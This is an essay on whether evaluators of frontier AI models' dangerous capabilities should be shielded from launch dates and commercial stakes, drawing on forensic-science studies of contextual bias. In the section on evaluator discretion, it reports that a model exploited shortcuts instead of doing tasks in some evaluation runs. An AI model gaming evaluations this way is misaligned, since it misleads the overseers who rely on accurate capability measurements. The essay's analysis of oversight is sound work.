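# Should dangerous capability evaluators be shielded from release dates and commercial stakes?

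## How a lab judges whether a model is dangerous

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do severe harm or help someone else do it, for instance by designing a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Companies that build the most advanced models (frontier models) run these tests before release. Many of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company plans stronger safeguards or a delay. After the tests, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, which is called the threshold judgment. The release decision, about whether, when and to whom to offer the model, comes later.

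Evaluators are the people, inside or outside the company, who run the tests or interpret the results. They often know when the model is due for release and what a "crossed" verdict would cost the company. Some forensic laboratories keep comparable information from their examiners because it can sway a verdict without bearing on the evidence. Shielding AI evaluators would mean keeping release dates and commercial stakes from them until they have recorded their judgment. The more the process relies on people's discretion, rather than on tests that give everyone the same answer, the more shielding could change the verdict.

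### One model from threat to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company tested in early 2026, is a good example. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies a new model, covers the testing for biological weapons risks in some detail.

A lab starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Companies usually consult outside specialists on their threat models, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. In one of Anthropic's threat models, a moderately resourced team backed by experts makes a novel weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

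The threshold expresses that story as a level of ability. For Mythos Preview, the threshold was whether the model could "significantly help" such a team. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to many models because they make people more productive. It applied a higher bar, roughly the value of constant access to a world-leading expert, and explained this reading in the same document that reported the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic revised the text in May, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

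Anthropic then ran automated tests of the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to design biological sequences, alongside slower work with people. In red teaming, experts probed the model and compared its help with that of sources and specialists of varying quality. In an uplift trial, which measures how much a model adds to what people can do, biologists with PhDs wrote catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic assessed whether the scenarios were feasible.

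A low score means little unless testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Anthropic's testers used a version without safeguards so that it would not refuse, gave it search and research tools, studied its failures and rewrote their prompts. For the automated tests, the company reported the highest score from any version it had tried, which leans towards caution. In the scenario trial, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

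Anthropic's own subject experts interpreted the evidence. They wrote up their findings, asked colleagues for comments and sent the file to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, for the final determination. Outside groups, including government bodies, had also tested the model, and Anthropic took their results into account. Although the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic released it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company noted that its scaling policy had not required this restriction.

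### Who signs

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still current when the company last updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), sets out a fuller procedure for Risk Reports, the overall assessments that the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, then colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that exists to hold the company to its public mission, learn of the decision afterwards. But Anthropic needs their explicit approval when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks that other developers already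 create.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep approval inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 leaves approval to internal governance bodies, including a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The names of these groups may have changed since, because companies revise such documents often; Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

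At Anthropic, the two people who sign the judgment also approve the release plans, so they can't be shielded from the launch date. Shielding could only cover the people who run the tests and write the draft, most of whom work for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that most of the evaluations were run in-house and that outside testers contributed to the risk determinations and the launch decision.

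### Tests that rule a danger out

It would hardly matter what evaluators knew about release dates or commercial stakes if all the evidence came from tests with a fixed pass mark. For some years, much of it did come from such tests, including rule-out tests, in which a model's failure counts as showing that it lacks a dangerous capability. The reasoning is that anyone able to do the dangerous thing must be able to do some easier task, so a model that can't do the easier task can't do the dangerous thing either.

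The Frontier Model Forum describes three common designs for assessing whether a model is dangerous. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the company already considers safe; if the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably poses no greater biological risk. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill that experts believe attackers need but lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices work through a core part of a mock attack with and without the model, and evaluators compare the results. This design costs the most, but it does not depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck.

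A model that fails one of these tests lacks the dangerous capability, provided that the capability really requires the task and the testers properly elicited the model's abilities. A model that passes may or may not have it. Once models pass every such test, the tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, and the lab has to rely on other evidence. Anthropic reached that point with Mythos Preview, which hit the ceiling on many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. That left trends in performance across models, which Anthropic called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from staff who had used the model, which it called "inherently subjective". Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, the company has also put less weight on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", and it now presents the evidence together with an overall judgment.

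The older method also involved human judgment, since somebody had to choose the necessary task. But they could choose it months before anyone had a launch date to think about. Evaluators who weigh mixed evidence as a whole do so at the end, when the date is close.

### Where evaluators have discretion

One early choice is which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of snapshots, and red teaming and uplift trials take too long to leave until the last one is ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, which it selected using automated scores and its knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It then argued from the automated scores that the released model was comparable. That argument is reasonable, but evaluators can be more or less ready to accept it.

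A larger choice is how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The software that evaluators use to run the model also affects its score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cybersecurity tasks when this software condenses earlier work so that the model can keep using it.

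Evaluators also have to decide when to stop testing. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on a set of simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end, so there was no natural stopping point. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. This is sound advice, but someone still has to judge whether the model's true score, which is unknown, is above or below the threshold. A short testing period can also end the tests before evaluators choose to stop, though that is a separate problem with its own remedy.

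How evaluators treat failed and suspect runs can change a result by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that would take a skilled human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successful runs the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR had good grounds for the correction, but errors in the other direction need the same attention. A refusal or a broken task recorded as a failure makes a model look less capable than it is, and an evaluator who prefers a low score has less reason to look for these errors.

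There has never been a firm definition of what counts as "close" to a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cleared models whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the current version, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer.

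Evaluators can still disagree about whether a model is dangerous when the test includes a number. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has probably brought about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. One condition for such an acceleration is that the pace of progress doubles. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that figures in a private Anthropic report implied a factor of 1.97. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

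Last, an evaluator can influence the verdict by choosing when to seek a second opinion, even if every expert answers honestly. Suppose a model is so near the line that any given expert has an even chance of saying "crossed". If the evaluator asks a second expert only after hearing "crossed", and goes by the second answer, the chance of a "crossed" verdict falls from a half to a quarter. If the evaluator asks again only after hearing "not crossed", it rises to three quarters.

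Outsiders can rarely check these choices unless the company writes them down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks companies to state which results would rule a capability in or out, the exact version tested and the number of runs. It also asks how much time was allowed for interpreting the results, whether there were notable disagreements about the interpretation, what finding would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the company registered that in advance. Such a record limits discretion even if the evaluators know the launch date, so it is partly an alternative to shielding.

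### What a "crossed" verdict costs

The most visible drawback is a more restricted product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of approved users received the less restricted version. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, which would presumably block more legitimate biologists.

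Anthropic plans to do more at the threshold for automated research. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats, to complete ambitious security projects, and to submit its reports to at least one disinterested outside reviewer. It would delay development only in some circumstances, chiefly if it had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a comparable model. Zinner recounts that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and was still "evaluating the implications".

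A delayed launch can cost far more than any of this. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

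The pressure on evaluators should be greatest the first time a model nears a threshold that brings new obligations. Where strong safeguards are already in place, as they are at Anthropic for known biological weapons, another finding that a model has crossed the threshold changes little, and Anthropic says it may then analyse the question in less detail. The pressure may also be lower than it was before 2026, since Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry and does not promise to adopt alone.

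### What "shielded" could mean

An evaluator might be shielded by not knowing the stakes, not being paid according to them, or not being overruled because of them. Any of these protections can exist without the others. An employee who owns shares in the company may not know the launch date, while a university virologist on a flat fee may know it exactly. An expert who owns no shares and doesn't know the date can still be overruled by the chief executive after finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

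Existing rules mostly address evaluators' financial interests and the risk that their findings will be overruled. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome finding. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that assess a model and the teams that develop it. This comes closer to shielding evaluators from commercial stakes, but a separate team can still know the release date. Anthropic's procedure for drafting and approving a Risk Report does not withhold that date from the experts who write it.

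The main question here is whether evaluators should know the stakes. A verdict might instead lean towards "not crossed" because of how evaluators are paid or because executives overrule them, and in those cases hiding the release date will do little. Evaluators who hold shares in the company know which verdict suits it without seeing a schedule. If executives overrule sound verdicts, shielding the evaluators' judgment doesn't address the problem. The remedies can still work together. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees, may not be paid by the company but still see its launch plans every day, so shielding might help even when evaluators are independent. Shielding also needs some protection against overruling, since the evaluators' verdict still goes to executives who know the stakes.

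## Which facts bear on the judgment and which do not

Evaluators need some background information, so a company that wants to shield them has to decide which facts to withhold. Forensic laboratories face the same decision, and many follow the US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015). The Commission, which advised the Justice Department, wanted examiners to rely only on information that helps them draw conclusions from the physical evidence they are examining. In its view, they should not rely on other information, even if it is true and would lead them to the right answer.

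### The relevance test

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, writes this test as a comparison of probabilities. Take an examiner who compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print. H is the hypothesis that both prints come from the same source, and A is the alternative, that they come from different sources. E is the evidence, meaning the features that the examiner observes in the two prints. CI is contextual information, anything else the examiner might learn about the case. The expression p(E|H) stands for the probability of seeing this evidence if H is true, and p(E|H,CI) is the same probability for someone who also knows the context. The context is irrelevant if

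p(E|H,CI) = p(E|H), and likewise p(E|A,CI) = p(E|A).

If it changes either probability, it is relevant.

Suppose the print at the crime scene came from a curved surface. Curvature distorts prints, so the examiner should expect some mismatch even if the same finger left both. The surface changes p(E|H), so the examiner needs to know about it. Now suppose the suspect has confessed. This makes it more likely that the suspect left the print. But whoever left it, the ridges will match just as closely with or without a confession, so the confession is irrelevant to the comparison.

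The confession still matters to the case because it changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, state the rule as posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds that H is true before anyone considers E. The likelihood ratio, p(E|H) divided by p(E|A), measures how strongly the evidence favours H. Forensic experts are often instructed to report only this ratio and leave the prior, and therefore the confession, to the court.

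Relevance also depends on the task. The Commission points out that witness statements can help someone decide which objects at a crime scene to examine and help police make sense of the results, but they don't help anyone compare two prints.

### What an AI evaluator may know

The Commission wrote its test for crime laboratories, so applying it to AI is an extension. Here, H is the hypothesis that a model has crossed a capability threshold, A is the hypothesis that it has not, and E is the scores, transcripts and expert observations from testing. A fact is relevant if it changes the probability of getting those results from a model that has crossed the threshold, or from one that hasn't.

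| What the evaluator may know | Does it change how probable the test results are? | Where else it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | No | Planning the tests; the release decision |
| Expected revenue | No | The release decision |
| A rival's launch | No | The release decision |
| Leaders' expectations | No | The prior, at most |
| The previous model's verdict | Not usually | The prior |
| Planned users | No | The risk of release |
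| Planned safeguards | No, unless they were active in the test | The risk of release |
| Time available for testing | Yes | Interpreting a low score |

Release dates, revenue and rivals clearly do not bear on the judgment. A given model on a given test is just as likely to produce a working attack whether it launches next week or next year, and whether or not a competitor launches first. Leaders' expectations are like the police's belief that a suspect is guilty, which Thompson lists as irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison. If a leader has good grounds for worry, such as something alarming that the model did in internal use, the evaluators should get the record of what it did and judge that for themselves.

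Planned users are a harder case because they greatly affect how risky a model is to release but not what it can do. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it reduced the number of people who could misuse the model without changing the model's abilities. An evaluator who knows that only vetted partners will get access might pass a borderline result. The company would then have a capability verdict that rests on an unstated assumption of restricted access, and might rely on it later when it opens the model to everyone. Evaluators do need to know about one group, the attackers in the threat model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on how much the model would help a well-resourced team, so the team is part of H.

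The same reasoning covers safeguards that the company plans to add, but not safeguards that were running during the test. A dangerous model behind a strict filter may refuse every question and score close to zero, so anyone who interprets the score has to know about the filter. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by testing versions without safeguards.

The previous model's verdict should inform the prior probability that the new model has crossed the threshold, not the evaluator's reading of the new test results. If the last model fell well short and the new one is only slightly better, it is reasonable to start by expecting the same verdict. Suppose the new results are three times as probable from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that hasn't. If the earlier verdict suggests a 5% chance that the new model has crossed, the results raise it to about 14%. If the starting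 point is 50%, they raise it to 75%. The results carry the same weight in both cases. An evaluator who treats them as weaker because the last model passed will report a ratio below three, and a decision-maker who multiplies the prior odds by that ratio will underestimate the chance that the new model has crossed.

Relative assessments are an exception, because evaluators need the older model's scores for comparison, and somebody must have established that the older model was safe. Evaluators can settle this when they design the test, before they see any results from the new model.

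A person who marks whether the model completed a task needs the transcript and the marking rules, but does not need to know how long the testers had. A person who interprets the resulting score does need to know this, because a dangerous model is more likely to score low after two days of elicitation than after two months. The number of hours is enough for this purpose, so the interpreter does not need to know the launch date that determined it.

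### How a small shift weakens a verdict

Release dates and revenue don't change the evidence, but they could change how strong the evidence must be before an evaluator says a model has crossed a capability threshold. That required strength is the evaluator's decision criterion. Thompson calls it a decision threshold, but it is separate from the capability threshold.

Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, explains the decision criterion with the example of a phone vibrating in someone's pocket. People who expect an important call respond to the faintest buzz and often reach for the phone for no reason, while people who dislike interruptions wait for a stronger buzz and miss calls. Both may feel the vibrations equally well. The criterion hardly matters when real calls feel very different from other sensations, but when they overlap, every criterion produces errors, and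 changing it reduces either false alarms or missed calls while increasing the other.

Thompson applied this to fingerprint examiners, using data from a large study of their accuracy. The model places each pair of prints on a scale of perceived similarity. Pairs from different fingers form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pairs from the same finger form a wider one with a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. Examiners reported an identification once similarity exceeded 2.97. Thompson divided the rate of true identifications by the rate of false ones to get the likelihood ratio of an identification.

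At the examiners' actual criterion of 2.97, the ratio is about 500. If the criterion slips to 2.75, the ratio falls to about 250, and at 2 it is only 38.7. (Recalculating from Thompson's rounded parameters gives somewhat lower figures of about 430, 232 and 37, but the pattern is the same.) The slip to 2.75 raises true identifications only from about 64% to 69% of same-finger pairs, while false identifications double from roughly 0.15% to 0.3% of different-finger pairs. An examiner might not notice this change, even though it halves the strength of an identification as evidence.

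In AI evaluation, the worrying shift is towards demanding more evidence before saying "crossed". As an invented example, suppose evaluators can sum up their evidence about a model in a single score. Scores for safe models follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, scores for dangerous models follow one with a mean of 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. One model in five is dangerous. If evaluators require a score above 1 to say "crossed", they clear 84% of safe models and 16% of dangerous ones, so "not crossed" has a likelihood ratio of 84 divided by 16, or about 5.3, in favour of safety. Now suppose the required score drifts up to 1.5 as a launch date approaches.

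| | Criterion at 1 | Criterion at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 16% | 31% |
| Safe models wrongly judged "crossed" | 16% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio of "not crossed" | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| Share of all verdicts that are correct | 84% | 88% |

With the drift, the evaluators miss almost twice as many dangerous models but are right more often, because most of the models in the example are safe and a reluctance to say "crossed" usually leads to the correct verdict. If half the models were dangerous, the same drift would cut the share of correct verdicts from 84% to 81%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to check evaluators for this kind of bias. Per 1,000 models, the drift prevents about 73 false alarms and adds 30 missed dangerous models, so it does net harm if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a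 false alarm. A miss is surely much worse than that when the danger is a weapon that could do more damage than COVID-19.

The size of the effect depends on the invented curves, and nobody has enough confirmed dangerous models to draw real ones. The direction is more certain. As long as a higher score is always stronger evidence of danger, raising the criterion makes a "not crossed" result weaker evidence of safety and a "crossed" result stronger evidence of danger.

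As Albright notes, someone who receives a single decision may not know whether it came from a perceptive examiner with a strict criterion or a poor one with a loose criterion. An "inconclusive" category doesn't help much, because it gives the examiner two hidden criteria, one at each edge of that category. In *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias*, Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022) simulated the path from forensic analysis to trial and found that minor early biases could compound into large ones in the final determination of guilt. An AI evaluator who chooses the snapshot, decides when to stop elicitation and interprets the score could be biased in the same direction at each step.

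### Who should set the criterion

A reasonable objection to keeping the stakes from evaluators is that the best criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is, and people who know nothing about that can't choose it well.

Thompson's own calculations give this some support. In one simple model, an eyewitness and a fingerprint examiner together determine a court's verdict, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The court does best when the examiner uses the strictest criterion Thompson considered (3.5) if only 10% of suspects are guilty, and the loosest (1.75) if 90% are. Examiners who knew how likely each suspect was to be guilty could, in principle, improve results by adjusting their criterion from case to case.

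Thompson still advises examiners against adjusting their criterion to the case. They hear about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case is not their job. A looser criterion also puts innocent people at greater risk. In the same model, lowering it from 3 to 1.75 raises the share of innocent suspects who are convicted from 1.6% to 8.1%. Thompson says examiners who do adjust their criterion should at least disclose that they have done so.

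The first of these reasons applies with some force to an AI company, where evaluators are likely to hear about the cost of a delay from colleagues who want to launch. The harm from missing a dangerous model falls mostly on outsiders, who take no part in those conversations. But somebody has to set the criterion, and no choice is neutral. Thompson wants forensic scientists to choose it together with legal professionals, because the balance between two kinds of error is a question of values as well as science. An AI company could similarly have the people accountable for the policy set the criterion before testing starts, taking into account the consequences of both errors. The evaluators would then need to know the criterion but not the revenue forecast behind it.

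Evaluators could also report only how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, as some European forensic examiners do. They would then have no criterion to shift. Thompson thinks it plausible that such reports are less open to bias, but warns that context might instead inflate the examiner's estimate of the strength of the evidence. Until someone has tested this, Thompson recommends blinding for laboratories that want to minimise bias, whichever format they use. An AI company that adopted strength-of-evidence reports would still need a rule for turning them into a threshold judgment, since its safeguards depend on a yes or a no.

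### The criminalist's paradox

Some task-irrelevant information helps examiners reach the right answer. In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, Thompson (2011) describes an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's. The examiner then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object and reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so the report is now more likely to be correct.

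But the jury also hears about the confession, so it counts the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint report, which it takes for independent evidence. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because an examiner who uses the confession to improve their own accuracy makes the court more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Suppose knowing about the confession raises the chance of a false match from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and nothing else changes. A reported match then carries half the evidential weight. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, it carries a tenth.

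Double counting does the most damage when the other evidence is mistaken, since that is when a court most needs an independent check. Josiah Sutton, a Texan, went to prison for rape after the victim identified him and a laboratory reported that he could not be excluded as a source of DNA from the crime. Later DNA tests cleared him. The analyst had known about the victim's identification before testing the DNA, and the victim had known about the DNA result when she testified, so the two pieces of evidence were not fully independent.

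A second opinion can fail in the same way. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting work. Colleagues who comment on an AI company's draft risk assessment are in a similar position, because they read the verdict along with the evidence. They may catch errors, but their agreement is weaker support than a judgment made without seeing the verdict.

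Another invented example shows how double counting could mislead an AI company. Its leaders initially put the chance that a new model has crossed a threshold at 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1 that it has not. A respected researcher who has used the model says it has not crossed, an opinion the researcher is three times as likely to give if that is true as if it is false. The evaluators' test results point the other way, and are twice as likely if the model has crossed as if it has not. Counting everything once gives odds of 4 × 3 ÷ 2, or 6 to 1, that the model has not crossed, which leaves a 14% chance that it has.

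Now suppose the evaluators heard the researcher's opinion and let it influence their report. The report then favours "not crossed" by 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 to 1. The leaders, who have also heard the researcher, multiply 4 × 3 × 1.5 and get 18 to 1, or about a 5% chance that the model has crossed. The researcher's opinion was worth having, but the leaders have counted it twice, so the report reassures them when the evaluators' own evidence should have made them more worried.

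Some critics argue that experienced forensic examiners should use helpful context, citing results in which fingerprint experts did better in some cases when they knew the DNA findings. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) describes this argument and quotes a reply from the researcher Jeff Kukucka that an untrained person could achieve respectable accuracy by copying the DNA result, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. The reply is convincing about what the examiner's opinion is worth, but it doesn't show how often double counting has led real courts to the wrong verdict. Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has tested this. It may be impossible to test, because it is so hard to establish whether a verdict was correct.

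Most philosophers accept that people should use all the relevant evidence they have. Sikorski and Gebharter argue that this principle fails for the fingerprint examiner, whose conclusion becomes evidence in someone else's reasoning, but still holds for the judge. Thompson makes a similar distinction in medicine, where a physician making a diagnosis should consider everything, but a specialist reading one scan for the physician should not. In an AI company, the executives who make the final threshold judgment are in the physician's position. They may weigh the previous verdict and the researcher's opinion together with the test results, provided that the evaluators haven't already taken that verdict and opinion into account.

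The distinction is less clear for AI than for fingerprints. Sikorski and Gebharter limit their exception to well-defined procedures, and concede that for methods such as interviews and case studies it can be unclear which information is relevant. Scoring a fixed benchmark is a well-defined procedure, but combining saturated tests, trends across models and staff impressions into an overall assessment is not. An expert making such an assessment may have good reason to consult the verdict on the previous model. A record of who had heard which opinions would at least let the executives discount for overlap.

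This uncertainty does not extend to commercial stakes. A revenue forecast is not evidence about what a model can do, so it changes neither the prior nor the likelihood ratio. A confession or a DNA result is evidence about who left the print, which is why defenders of context can argue that it makes an examiner more accurate. A launch date might carry a little information if leaders chose an early one because they already believed the model was safe, but that information is only their own opinion, which they will take into account anyway when they read the report.

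## Contextual bias in forensic science

In March 2004, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag connected to the attack and sent images of it to the FBI, which searched a database covering more than 47 million people and got back a list of the closest prints. On March 19, an examiner named Green matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit and later a court-appointed expert agreed. All four were wrong, and Spanish police traced the print to another man, Daoud. Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologized.

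*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006), found that the misidentification was partly due to bad luck. Up to ten features of Mayfield's fingerprint lined up with features of Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. The search made such a coincidence more likely because the software picks out the most similar prints on file, whether or not the right one is among them.

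Another cause was that Green reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. To run the search, Green encoded seven features of the print from the bag before seeing any candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven, and each change improved the fit. Daoud's prints later showed that the original reading had been right on four of those five. Five of the 15 matching features on Green's final chart did not exist on Daoud's finger.

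Green let Mayfield's print change a reading of the other print that should have been settled beforehand. This part of the error was not contextual bias in the strict sense, because an examiner has to see both prints to compare them, which made Mayfield's print task-relevant information.

A panel of seven fingerprint experts, convened by the FBI for two days in June 2004, put more weight on context. The panel blamed the pressure of a high-profile case and thought that knowing Green's conclusion had swayed the later examiners. The Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and documents, found neither point proven. Green had searched for seven other prints from the same investigation, under the same pressure, without identifying anyone. The verifier had left no notes and declined an interview. The unit chief did admit that respect for his two colleagues had biased his informal review.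 He also said that since taking over in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications.

The Inspector General also pointed out that the court-appointed expert did not answer to the FBI and still reached the same conclusion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert must have known the FBI's verdict too. The expert later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

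Irrelevant facts about Mayfield probably biased the examiners later. The laboratory did not know his religion on March 19, but by April 13, when the Spanish police reported that the print was not his, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The laboratory did not find out why the Spanish police disagreed before telling the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident". The Inspector General thought that the facts about Mayfield had likely contributed to this, although the laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more. The unit chief conceded that the examiners might have been more sceptical and caught the error if the suspect had not had such a background.

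### Experiments on working examiners

A single case can't show what the examiners would have decided if they had known less, so Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) ran an experiment using the Mayfield error as context. They gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. The experts had agreed to be tested but did not know when or whether it would happen. According to the British Psychological Society, only one expert still declared a match, while three said the prints did not match and one could not decide. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that nobody would change their mind.

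The result is striking, but the sample was tiny and there was no control group. The story was also unusually strong. Telling examiners that a match was a notorious mistake more or less gives them the answer, which information about a suspect does not normally do.

Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary context in a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors*. According to a presentation to the National Academies, six experienced examiners each received eight sets of prints they had judged before. Some of the prints now came with word that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, which is at most about eight of 48. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, because fingerprint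 examiners disagree even without such context. When two prints come from the same finger, a second examiner reproduces a colleague's identification about 87% of the time.

DNA analysis has a reputation for relying less on judgment than other forensic methods. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) tested this using evidence from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required corroboration for his testimony to be admitted. The laboratory's analysts provided it when they examined a mixture of several people's DNA and concluded that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data and technical details to 17 analysts at another laboratory but told them nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man,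 four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

This study's design can't prove that context biases DNA analysis, though researchers often cite it as proof. Nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear about the plea bargain, and the original analysts may have differed from the other 17 in training or in the rules they followed. Dror and Hampikian say only that context "may have" influenced the original conclusion. Their firmer finding is that the 17 disagreed with one another, even though they worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and knew nothing about the case. The paper also describes an exercise in which many laboratories used identical data to calculate how rare a matching profile would be. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in a quadrillion (a million billion). Context could easily influence how analysts interpret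 evidence this ambiguous.

The best-designed of these experiments used the kind of search that led the FBI to Mayfield. Dror and colleagues (2012), whose work Stewart and Kukucka summarise, ran unknown fingerprints through computer searches and shuffled the results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on the print at the top of the list and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Because the order was random, the prints themselves can't explain the difference.

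### Two recent experiments with faces

Face comparison has become a popular way to study the same problem, because researchers can recruit many people online and know the right answer to every question. The drawback is that the participants are usually members of the public.

Stewart and Kukucka showed 148 people a surveillance image of a robber and three presumably innocent candidates whom facial recognition software had supposedly found. They randomly assigned one candidate a history of similar crimes, one a prison term that covered the time of the robbery, and one a history of service in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with similar past crimes, 26% chose the one who had supposedly been in prison, and 23% chose the one from the Coast Guard.

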